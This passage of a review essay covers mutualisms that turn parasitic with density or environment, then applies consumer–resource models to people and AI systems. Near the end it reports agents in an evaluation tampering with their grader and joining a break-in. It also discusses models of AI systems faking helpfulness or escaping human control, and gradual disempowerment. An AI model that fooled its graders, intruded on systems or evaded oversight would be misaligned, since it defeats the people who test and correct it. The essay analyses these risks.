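For the pair of mouth bacteria described earlier, the method also gives the effect of *Streptococcus mutans* on *S. parasanguinis*. At a supply of 2 units, *S. mutans* would need 1.08 units to match its growth in the mixture. On the remaining 0.92 units, *S. parasanguinis* could grow at only 0.29 per hour. It grows at 0.51 in the mixture and 0.63 alone, so it gains 0.22 from *S. mutans* and loses about 0.34 to competition.

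Ansari and colleagues applied the method to all 28 pairs of eight mouth bacteria. Of the 56 effects of one species on another, 24 were positive overall and 32 negative, but every one combined some help with some harm. *Actinomyces viscosus*, for example, slowed the growth of *Streptococcus sanguinis* by only 0.12 per hour, because its harm (0.84) was largely offset by its help (0.73). A modest change in the help or the harm could reverse the sign of such an effect.

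More food can also turn a harmful partner into a helpful one. As the food supply rose from 2 to about 3.5 units, *Bifidobacterium lactis* increasingly harmed *A. viscosus*. The harm then shrank, and above about 7 units *B. lactis* became helpful. *A. viscosus* helped *B. lactis* throughout, so the pair changed from exploitation to mutualism, the opposite of what happened in the yeasts.

Ansari and colleagues explain that well-fed microbes may release more by-products for others to use. In the yeast experiment, by contrast, the added amino acids replaced those the partners supplied. The effect of richer conditions may therefore depend on whether the extra resource replaces the partner's contribution or increases it. The yeast result is better established because the growth rates for the mouth bacteria came from computer models of their metabolism rather than from cultures.

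They also reanalysed Hoek and colleagues' yeast data, using settled densities in place of growth rates:

| Tryptophan added (micromolar) | Change as the supply rises past this level |
|---|---|
| About 2 | Competition first appears |
| About 3 | M1's density in the mixture starts to fall |
| About 5 | The help each strain gives the other starts to decline |
| About 8 | M1 becomes sparser than it would be alone |
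| About 16 | M2 no longer gains from M1 |

M1 therefore did worse both because competition was increasing and because, above about 5 micromolar, it received less help. These changes began well before M1 fell below its solo density, so estimating help and competition separately might reveal a coming reversal before the net effect does. But Ansari and colleagues already knew the outcome when they found this pattern. They also did not know at which supplies the amino acids stopped being the limiting nutrient, so they calculated a range of estimates from two different assumptions.

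### Worms that clean crayfish

Branchiobdellids are small worms that live on crayfish and, as far as biologists know, reproduce only there. Many eat the film of microbes and debris that builds up on the host, including its gills, but some also eat the host's tissue. Researchers can set the number of worms on each crayfish, so the pair is well suited to testing the effect of density.

In *Servants, scoundrels, and hitchhikers*, Skelton, Farrell and colleagues (2013) review three such experiments in streams. Two used the crayfish *Cambarus chasmodactylus* and the worm *Cambarincola ingens* in North Carolina, for 71 days in 2008 and 103 days in 2010. The third used a different crayfish and worm in South Carolina, for 81 days. In all three, compared with crayfish that had no worms, those with low to intermediate numbers grew more and those with the most grew slightly less.

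The worms' net contribution was thus positive at moderate densities and negative at high ones, with only their initial number varied. This is the most direct field evidence reviewed here that crowding can reverse a partner's effect, although Skelton and colleagues describe the reduction in growth as marginal.

Worms affected crayfish survival as well as growth. Creed, Brown and Rollins (2009), in *Complex effects in a cleaning symbiosis*, reported on the 2008 experiment, in which each crayfish started with 0, 4 or 12 worms. Crayfish with 4 worms grew most, and those with 12 grew less than those with none, but both groups with worms survived better than the group without. Twelve worms were therefore parasites if judged by growth but mutualists if judged by survival. Their effect on the crayfish population would depend on growth, survival and reproduction.

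Crayfish that carried more worms also had more scars on their gills. Crowded worms probably run out of film to eat and turn to gill tissue, as *Reduced aggression and foraging efficiency of invasive signal crayfish* suggests. If so, each worm does more harm when there are more of them, unlike the consumers in Holland and DeAngelis's equations. Those equations could still produce a similar curve, but for a different reason.

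In nature, crayfish may prevent much of this harm by grooming off worms. Twelve worms were more than crayfish usually carried at these sites. When researchers put about twice the usual number on *C. chasmodactylus*, the crayfish quickly groomed some off, leaving about as many as had increased growth in the earlier experiments. Another crayfish, *Orconectes cristavarius*, began grooming vigorously after researchers added a single worm. Grooming also complicates the growth experiments, which controlled only the starting number of worms, because crayfish could then remove worms and the remaining worms could reproduce.

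The worms' effect also depends on the environment. In a laboratory experiment on Korean crayfish, worms increased their hosts' growth when conditions favoured microbial films and had no measurable effect otherwise. *C. chasmodactylus* also removed more worms when its shell and gills had less film on them, which is when cleaning would help it least.

Not all worms have the same effect. In a 115-day experiment, the worm *Cambarincola fallax* had no effect on its host's growth, moulting or stamina. In *Reduced aggression and foraging efficiency of invasive signal crayfish*, infested animals grew as fast as uninfested ones but were less aggressive and less efficient at finding food, a possible harm that measuring growth alone would have missed.

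### Flowers that receive too many visits

The benefit of pollination levels off as visits increase, but some costs may keep growing, because insects can damage flowers as they feed or remove pollen that earlier visitors left.

Morris, Vázquez and Chacoff (2010), in *Benefit and cost curves for typical pollination mutualisms*, counted insect visits to individual flowers of three plants. They bagged branches before the flowers opened, uncovered them for different lengths of time and later measured each flower's success. They compared ten possible curves for each plant, penalising those with more parameters.

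| Plant | Flowers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atamisque, an Argentine desert shrub | 157 | Share of flowers setting fruit | Peaked at 8 visits and fell to zero after 10 |
| Bluebells, a herb in Alaska | 670 | Seeds per flower | Rose and levelled off |
| Grapefruit | 190 | Pollen on the stigma, which receives it | Levelled off or fell slightly; the data could not show which |

Atamisque comes closest to a reversal, but these data cannot distinguish the loss of all benefit from harm, because unvisited flowers also rarely set fruit and a flower cannot produce fewer than zero fruits. To show harm, researchers would have to find that visits also reduced the plant's growth, its survival or the success of its other flowers. Morris and colleagues did not identify what caused the decline. They also did not assign the number of visits at random, so the flowers that attracted the most insects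 may have differed in other ways.

In bluebells, researchers could separate visits that benefit the plant from those that only harm it. Bumblebees sometimes rob flowers by chewing through the base and taking nectar without touching the pollen or the stigma. Among flowers with the same number of ordinary visits, those that had also been robbed generally produced fewer seeds. The gap narrowed as ordinary visits increased, which may explain why an earlier experiment, with longer exposure to insects, had found no harm from robbing.

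Morris and colleagues also propose a way to measure the cost of ordinary visits. If researchers first pollinate flowers fully by hand, visits can bring no further benefit, so any loss as visits increase must be a cost. This would separate the benefit and cost curves, which an ordinary fruit count combines.

Sáez, Morales and colleagues (2014) covered a much wider range of visits in *Extremely frequent bee visits increase pollen deposition but reduce drupelet set in raspberry*, which compared 16 fields in Argentine Patagonia. Ash from a 2011 volcanic eruption had killed many bumblebees and native bees in some places and few in others, and only some growers kept honeybee hives. Almost all visits came from honeybees or *Bombus terrestris*, an invasive bumblebee.

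A raspberry is a cluster of small drupelets, each of which develops from a separate pistil with its own stalk, or style. Bees can break the styles before the pollen has fertilised the flower. The fields at the two extremes compared as follows:

| | Fewest visits | Most visits |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per flower per day | About 4 | About 300 |
| Pollen grains per stigma | About 30 | About 50 |
| Damaged styles | Almost none | About 80% |
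| Drupelets per fruit | About 70 | About 50 |

The flowers in the fields with the most bee visits therefore had more pollen but produced smaller fruit. In six of the fields, Sáez and colleagues added extra pollen to some flowers by hand. This made no difference to the fruit, even where bees were scarcest. About 10 bee visits over a flower's life of two and a half days provided enough pollen.

In *When mutualism goes bad*, Aizen, Morales and colleagues (2014) report an experiment that supports the explanation. Researchers pollinated flowers by hand and cut the styles either 1 to 5 hours or 25 to 30 hours later. Early cutting prevented drupelets from developing, presumably because the pollen had not yet reached the ovules.

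The number and type of bees both mattered. Sáez and colleagues found that stigmas had more pollen when honeybees visited more often, but they found no such effect for bumblebees, whose visits caused more damage. Replacing honeybees with bumblebees would therefore make the average visit more harmful, even if the number of visits stayed the same.

By the marginal test, extra bees harmed the raspberries across much of this range. But the study had no bee-free fields, so we cannot tell whether even 300 visits a day were worse than none. Raspberry flowers can set fruit without bees, but the fruit is more often malformed and has fewer drupelets.

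This case still resembles the one-way model in which a consumer receives growing support from elsewhere. The honeybees live in managed hives, and the bumblebees feed on many other plants, so neither declines when raspberries do badly. The supplier's response differs from the model, because growers decide how many raspberry plants there are, and a poor crop need not reduce that number the next year.

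Sáez and colleagues recommend controlling the invasive bumblebee first and the number of honeybee hives second. Their results do not support removing all pollinators.

### Fungi in roots and aphids with ants

Gange and Ayres (1999), in *On the relation between arbuscular mycorrhizal colonization and plant 'benefit'*, proposed that a plant benefits most when mycorrhizal fungi colonise an intermediate share of its roots. They defined benefit as

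100 × (m − n)/n

where m is the size or another measure of one plant with the fungus, and n is the average for plants without it. A positive value passes the net-contribution test, and a falling curve fails the marginal test.

The proposed hump-shaped relation between colonisation and plant benefit could explain why some experiments appear to find no effect. In one illustration, benefit peaks when the fungus occupies about 37 percent of the roots. A fungicide that reduces colonisation from 60 percent to 10 percent can leave the plant with the same benefit, because the two levels lie on opposite sides of the peak. A researcher who compared only the averages for treated and untreated plants might conclude that the fungus had no effect. A smaller reduction, from 60 percent to near the peak, would improve plant growth and make the fungus look like a parasite.

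Gange and Ayres found curved relationships in four sets of data. For creeping thistle, a curve with one bend explained 65 percent of the variation in benefit among about 60 plants, some of which had received fungicide. For horseweed, a more flexible curve explained 64 percent among about 100 plants with different amounts of added fungus. In a reanalysis of 78 field trials, a curve explained about 30 percent of the variation in yield, though there was no straight-line relationship. The fourth set, for two grasses, had only six points per graph.

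The fit of these curves does not show that the fungus became harmful, because benefit can peak and fall without dropping below zero. Gange and Ayres also forced their curves through zero benefit at zero colonisation, which they acknowledge affected the statistical tests. Experimenters cannot fully control percentage colonisation either. If a plant grows poorly for another reason, the same amount of fungus may fill a larger share of its smaller root system.

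The shape of the relationship also depends on the fungus. Vannette and Hunter (2011) studied milkweed with two fungal species. The plant's response to *Scutellospora pellucida* was curved, whereas *Glomus etunicatum* caused a steep decline in growth and appeared to be a parasite, so an average over both fungi would not accurately describe the plant's response to either one.

Soil nutrients can produce a similar change. Reynolds (2005) found that fungi did not help perennial plants from abandoned fields obtain nitrogen when it was scarce. The results fitted earlier evidence that the fungi can become parasites that drain the plant's carbon when phosphorus is plentiful. Gange and Ayres suggest that more phosphorus would move the peak of their curve to a lower level of colonisation, but their four data sets do not test this. Neuhauser and Fargione's model predicts the same shift.

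Researchers studying ants and aphids have looked at the supplier's density as well as the consumer's. Breton and Addicott (1992), in *Density‐Dependent Mutualism in an Aphid‐Ant Interaction*, studied whether the benefit of ants to aphids on fireweed depended on the number of aphids. Morris and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the benefits and costs of mutualism vary with the partners' densities.

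Ants can also eat the aphids they tend, so the harm each ant does can vary. Offenberg (2001) points out that if ants exploit aphids more when sugar is plentiful, plants may protect themselves from aphids by offering the ants nectar. In terms of the one-way model, food from elsewhere would then raise both the number of consumers and the harm each one does.

### Reversals and shrinking benefits

The strongest measurements support different conclusions:

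| Partners | What varied | Comparison without partner | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two yeasts | Food supply | Yes | True reversal for M1 |
| Crayfish and worms | Number of worms | Yes | Small reversal in growth, but not in survival |
| Raspberries and bees | Number and type of bees | No | Shrinking benefit |
| Atamisque and insects | Visits per flower | Yes | Benefit disappears |
| Bluebells and insects | Visits per flower | Yes | Benefit levels off |
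| Thistles or horseweed and fungi | Share of roots colonised | Yes | Benefit follows a curve; reversal uncertain |

True reversals are therefore easier to find when the environment changes than when only density does. Frederickson and colleagues observed another environmental reversal when they grew ant-plants without herbivores. Mian and colleagues describe density-driven transitions in mutualisms as poorly documented.

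Benefits may level off more often than they decline. Morris and colleagues collected other studies that varied either the number of visits to flowers or the time flowers were exposed to insects. With ordinary pollinators, plant reproduction most often levelled off, and next most often rose in a straight line over the whole range observed. In both studies of figs, whose pollinators' larvae eat some of the seeds, reproduction peaked at an intermediate number of visits. But few of the studies they found controlled the number of visits, and an experiment that doesn't test high enough densities will miss a decline.

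None of these studies fitted Holland and DeAngelis's equations to its data, and none observed a supplier population collapsing because its partner had become too dense. Most followed individual hosts for a season or less, whereas the predicted collapse would occur in a population over generations. Slower growth in a crayfish or fewer drupelets on a raspberry shows that a partner can impose a cost. To predict what will happen to the host population, an ecologist would also need to know how that cost affects survival and reproduction, and how the partner population responds.

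In the one-way model, e₁, the supplier density at which a consumer feeds at half its maximum rate, helps determine whether a decline is gradual or a collapse is sudden. That measurement is missing, but researchers could estimate e₁ by keeping the number of consumers constant, changing the number of suppliers and measuring how much each consumer takes. For bees, they could remove some of the open flowers and count visits to the rest. If the bees still made almost as many visits in total, each remaining flower would receive more of them, as happens in the model when e₁ is low. If the bees left for other plants, e₁ would be high and a sudden collapse less likely.

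Hoek and colleagues' design, with its 48 starting mixtures, could be used to test the threshold itself. The experiment would need two microbes that exchange something useful, at least one of which can consume the other's living cells or a nutrient the other needs. If the equations are right about overexploitation, mixtures with too many consumers would lose their supplier even when both species started at densities high enough to support each other.

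## Applying the models to people and AI systems

Several researchers have modelled people and AI systems as interacting populations or as rival users of resources. These models substitute for laboratory experiments, which can't mix people and AI systems at many starting densities to see which mixtures collapse. None of the models appears to use Holland and DeAngelis's equations.

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*, cites Holland and colleagues' 2002 paper on benefit and cost curves, but gives people and AI systems linear effects on each other. In the general equations, every variable changes in the direction that most increases a single overall score. An AI system's effect on a person therefore always equals the person's effect on the AI system. The equations cannot describe parasitism, because neither can gain from a partner that it harms. In simulations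 of a simpler version, run from a grid of starting values, 52.5 percent of starting points led to coexistence and 40.5 percent to domination by AI, but these shares are not the probabilities of those outcomes.

Korinek's *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018) comes closer to a consumer–resource model. People and machines both use part of the economy's output, which maintains them or lets them multiply, and both supply labour that produces more output. Production also needs a resource that neither can make more of, such as land or energy. Supporting more machines leaves less for people when the machines are unproductive, but if they are productive enough, the economy can support more people with machines than without them.

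Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, let both populations grow. In simplified notation, the growth rate of the human population is

g + E × [fB − (1 − f)C]

Here g is growth without AI, and E is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI systems per person. A share f of AI activity helps people, with benefit B, and the rest does harm C. More AI makes the effect on growth larger, but whether it is positive depends on f.

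Density matters indirectly, by changing which AI systems spread. Helping people uses resources that a system could have used to copy itself, but people are more likely to restore helpful systems after a failure that hits a whole family of models at once. If people can do only a fixed amount of restoration, each system gets less help as the AI population grows. Systems that can recover by themselves also gain less from helping people.

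In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, failures occur in 5 percent of training cycles and helping costs a system 10 percent of its resources. People restore helpful systems with 98 percent accuracy, and half of the systems would recover unaided. Suppose also that a helpful system does twice as much good as an unhelpful one does harm. Solving the equations gives:

| AI population relative to people's capacity to restore it | Share of activity that helps people | Net effect per unit of exposure |
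|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 48% | +0.43 |
| 0.1 | 43% | +0.29 |
| 0.3 | 33% | About 0 |
| 0.5 | 23% | −0.30 |
| 1 | 0% | −1.00 |

Growth alone therefore turns help into harm, but only by changing how individual systems behave. The table assumes the AI population adjusts at once, but in Lo and Zhao's simulations, AI populations released from human control took a median of 600 to 2,200 training cycles, depending on the parameters, to get close to the favoured mix. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts".

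### The one-way model, term by term

In the one-way model, people would be the supplier, M1, and AI systems the consumer, M2. AI density could mean the number of running copies or the amount of computing power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that an AI agent needs computing power as a person needs food, but that an agent with more computing power can perform more operations. Counting agents would therefore miss much of what they consume. Lo and Zhao count fixed units of computing power, each enough to run one copy of a reference model, so a larger model counts as several units.

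People are harder to fit into the equations because AI could make them poorer or less free without changing their number. M1 might therefore better represent the resources people control than the number of people.

| Term | Possible meaning | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | Computing power in use | Electricity use, as a rough substitute |
| Service to M1 | Work, information and income that people gain from AI | Separate benefits, but no curve across AI densities |
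| M1's loss | Electricity, chips, money, data and attention that people give up | Total use of some of these, but rarely the loss to people |
| e₁ | How scarce people's resources must become before AI takes much less | Nothing |
| M2's gain | AI growth that depends on customers, investors and workers | Funding |
| r₂ | AI growth that would continue without people's support | Nothing |
| d₂ | Limits on AI growth, such as full electricity grids | Some shortages |

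Attention is one resource that people may supply without noticing. The Genetic Literacy Project's *What will humans be like generations from now* (2025) compares social media to a mutualist that became a parasite, because platforms that began as a useful way to stay in touch later took time away from sleep and other people. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) proposes a way to quantify such exchanges between a user and a machine, with user studies planned to calibrate it.

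The least measured term, r₂, may matter most, because raising it pushed the supplier past a fold in the one-way example. AI systems today need people to build data centres, make chips, pay for electricity and repair faults. r₂ would rise if robots ran the supply chain for computing, or if AI systems earned enough from customers other than people to pay for their own operation.

Lo and Zhao also find that if AI systems cannot recover from failures by themselves, the AI population collapses before it can drive people to extinction, because a shrinking human population restores fewer of them. This protection disappears if AI systems can recover and grow alone. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of failures, AI became helpful enough for lasting human growth within ten human generations in 52 percent of cases.

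### Electricity as a measured cost

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (*AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, Enlit World, April 2026). The International Energy Agency expects this to grow by about 16 percent a year under governments' stated policies, reaching about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 (*IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, Asianet Newsable, November 2026). AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, or nearly 390 terawatt-hours.

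These figures measure how much electricity data centres use, but not how this affects other users. If new power stations supply all the extra electricity without raising anyone else's costs, other users lose nothing. If the grid is already full, the same consumption could raise bills or delay connections for homes and factories. The conversion rate from resources taken to harm done, q in Holland and DeAngelis's notation, is still unknown.

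The cost probably also varies by place. The agency's outlook names Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland as places where planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support, and not all of them will be built. Utilities and regulators decide how to divide the cost of new lines and power stations among customers, so a global total cannot show whether a household near a data centre is paying for capacity it does not use.

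### Whether the benefits level off

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Governance of Technological Transition*, tried to measure a benefit by fitting the Lotka–Volterra equations to annual Chinese data from 2016 to 2023. They used the funding raised by AI companies to represent AI capital, and average wages multiplied by employment to represent labour. In the fitted equations, AI capital raises the total wage bill, while labour slightly slows the growth of AI capital.

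The size of the estimated benefit is hard to believe. Solving the equations gives a wage bill of about 24,000 billion yuan a year without AI and 44,000 billion with it. The actual wage bill was 22,770 billion in 2016, so in the model, almost all the wage growth since then comes from AI. Yet Wang and Hu's figure for AI capital in 2023 was only 214 billion yuan. AI capital and wages both rose every year, and the model includes no other cause of rising wages, so eight years of data cannot isolate the contribution of AI. The coefficient for the benefit is constant, so it also cannot show whether the benefit is levelling off.

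The benefit of adding AI agents to a single task probably levels off. Lo and Zhao note that OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. The last thousand agents probably added less than the first thousand, much as a flower gains little from another visit once it has enough pollen. But agents can move to other problems, while bees are limited by the number of flowers available. The total benefit may therefore keep growing as long as people have other valuable tasks for AI to do.

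Better AI models can also increase the most that AI systems can contribute to any one task. A curve measured with this year's systems might therefore level off at a density where adding more of next year's systems would still help a great deal.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied small populations of AI agents competing for a shared resource, such as charging slots or bandwidth. When the resource was scarce, using a variety of models and letting them learn made overload more common. When it was abundant, the same changes reduced overload to almost zero. Whether the changes helped or harmed the group depended partly on how scarce the resource was, just as the effect of ants on a plant depends partly on whether herbivores are present.

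### Harm at the margin and harm overall

Korinek's framework lets us compare benefits and costs in the same unit, economic output. Suppose, for illustration, that people produce 100 units without machines, that M machines add 20√M units, and that each machine uses up 1 unit. Each added machine adds less output than the last because land and energy are limited.

| Machines | Output they add | Output they use | Net gain for people | Effect of one more machine |
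|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 25 | +75 | +1.00 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | +100 | 0 |
| 225 | 300 | 225 | +75 | −0.33 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 625 | 500 | 625 | −125 | −0.60 |

Between 100 and 400 machines, each added machine leaves people worse off, but they still have more than they would with none. This could justify slowing or reversing the growth, but not switching off every machine. If machines became 50 percent more productive, adding 30√M units, the thresholds would rise to 225 and 900. Harm from an added machine today would then be weak evidence of how the same number of machines would affect people later.

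A comparison with no AI could use either people's lives before AI or what would happen if the relationship broke down now. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, separates these in a model of bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. Mohseni counts the relationship as mutualism only if people are better off than before AI, but bargaining guarantees them only what they would get if the relationship broke down.

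Suppose that AI makes resources four times as productive in people's hands. In Mohseni's model, people then need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as before AI. An AI that does not care about people will leave them that much only if it still gets more by cooperating than it could get alone. If it could produce half as much without people as with them, it would leave them up to half of the resources, and both sides could gain. If it could produce 80 percent as much alone, it would leave them at most 20 percent, and their payoff would be no more than 0.55, compared with 0.63 before AI.

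They might still accept. If a breakdown in the relationship took away half of what they had before AI, they would end up at 0.32. Losing the AI would make them worse off, even though they would have been better off if it had never arrived. If a survey showed that people could not manage without AI, we still could not tell which of these situations they were in.

### Where the comparison breaks down

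The most important difference from the ecological models is that people decide how many copies of an AI system run. Ants multiply when they have eaten, whereas a company starts another copy because it expects someone to pay for it. Operators can also stop copies within minutes and replace a harmful system with a better one. Of the earlier examples, managed honeybees on a raspberry farm are more similar to AI systems in this respect than ants on a wild tree.

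This control works only if people can recognise harm. Lo and Zhao consider a penalty that restricts the copying of AI systems judged unhelpful, where people misjudge 10 percent of cases. In their example, being helpful reduces a system's growth by 10 percent, faking helpfulness by 15 percent and escaping human control by 20 percent. Helpful systems spread fastest if the penalty cuts growth by between about 12 and 56 percent. Unhelpful systems do better if the penalty is weaker, and systems that fake helpfulness do better if it is stronger, because helpful systems are sometimes penalised by mistake.

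Lo and Zhao cite a case of AI agents working against the people testing them. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. This case does not show that such behaviour spreads from one generation of models to the next, because that would depend on which models developers chose to keep.

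Prices are another restraint, because electricity normally becomes more expensive when it is scarce, which gives operators a reason to stop their least valuable work. In the one-way model, this would resemble a high e₁, which makes a decline more gradual. But a price reflects what buyers can pay as well as what they need, so a data centre can outbid a household. Prices also leave out harms that nobody is charged for, such as some kinds of pollution.

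People can also expand the supply by building power stations and chip factories. Copying a text to train a model does not use it up, although its author may lose income. Expansion is slower in the short run. The International Energy Agency's outlook lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. These bottlenecks raise costs for other users, but they also limit how fast AI can grow.

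Gains and losses also fall on different people, whereas M1 is a single population with one growth rate. A worker may lose a job to a system that makes a customer's purchases cheaper, and the company's shareholders may gain more than the customer. The total could be positive even if most people lost. A useful test would compare outcomes separately for workers, customers, owners and people who live near data centres.

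Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether growing dependence could eventually join the separate populations of people and AI systems into a single unit on which natural selection acts. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this with the ancient fusion of two microbes that produced complex cells, and calls the idea speculative.

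For that to happen, combinations of people and AI would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, as the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains. Rainey (2025), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes between replicating AI lineages and a central AI that influences people but does not reproduce with them. A two-species model suits the replicating lineages better, because a central system that people build and enlarge is closer to infrastructure, and its growth rate depends on how much they decide to invest.

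### When AI systems earn, own or allocate resources

All these restraints assume that people control the money. In the example with 20√M, suppose that AI systems sell their work for what the last machine adds to output. Their numbers would stop growing at 100, where that income just covers the 1 unit each machine uses. The machines would add 200 units of output and use 100, and the other 100 would go to whoever owns the scarce land and energy.

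If people own the land and energy, they keep this surplus, although it may go to only a few of them. If AI systems own the land and energy and spend the surplus on more machines, the number of machines can rise to 400, leaving nothing for people. The technology and input prices could be the same in both cases. Korinek likewise argues that the division of resources depends on who controls them, and that an economy run by machines for machines is possible.

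People's control could weaken even if AI systems owned nothing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. In the United States, pay for labour is about 60 percent of output, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. If AI replaced most labour, people would lose much of the income that lets them influence what the economy produces.

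Companies might then let AI choose investments and suppliers because competitors that did so made faster or better decisions. People could still legally own the companies but have little influence over how the companies spent money. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people remain wealthy but control a shrinking share of the economy, and a more extreme one, in which AI outbids them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities. In the milder case, AI could count as beneficial under every income-based test even as people lost control.

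This argument has opponents. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios and says they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mohseni discusses two further replies. The economist Robin Hanson holds that people could live on income from what they own, as retired people do, if everyone accepted the same law. Barnett argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them.

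Hanson's reply depends on property rights lasting after people have lost the power to enforce them. Barnett's reply is stronger when AI and people want different things than when both need the same land or electricity. A consumer with no reason to harm a supplier can still harm it by using what the supplier needs.

Korinek suggests that governments could address that competition by guaranteeing people a subsistence income, reserving some property rights for them or steering technological progress. Reserving rights to land or energy would limit how much AI systems could take, even if they could pay more than people. In the one-way model, a similar cap on each supplier's loss removed the threshold for collapse.

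Researchers could begin to estimate r₂ by measuring how much computing power is paid for with income that AI systems control and no person could redirect. The measure Wang and Hu used, funding raised by AI companies, does not separate growth that depends on money people can still withhold from growth that would continue without them.
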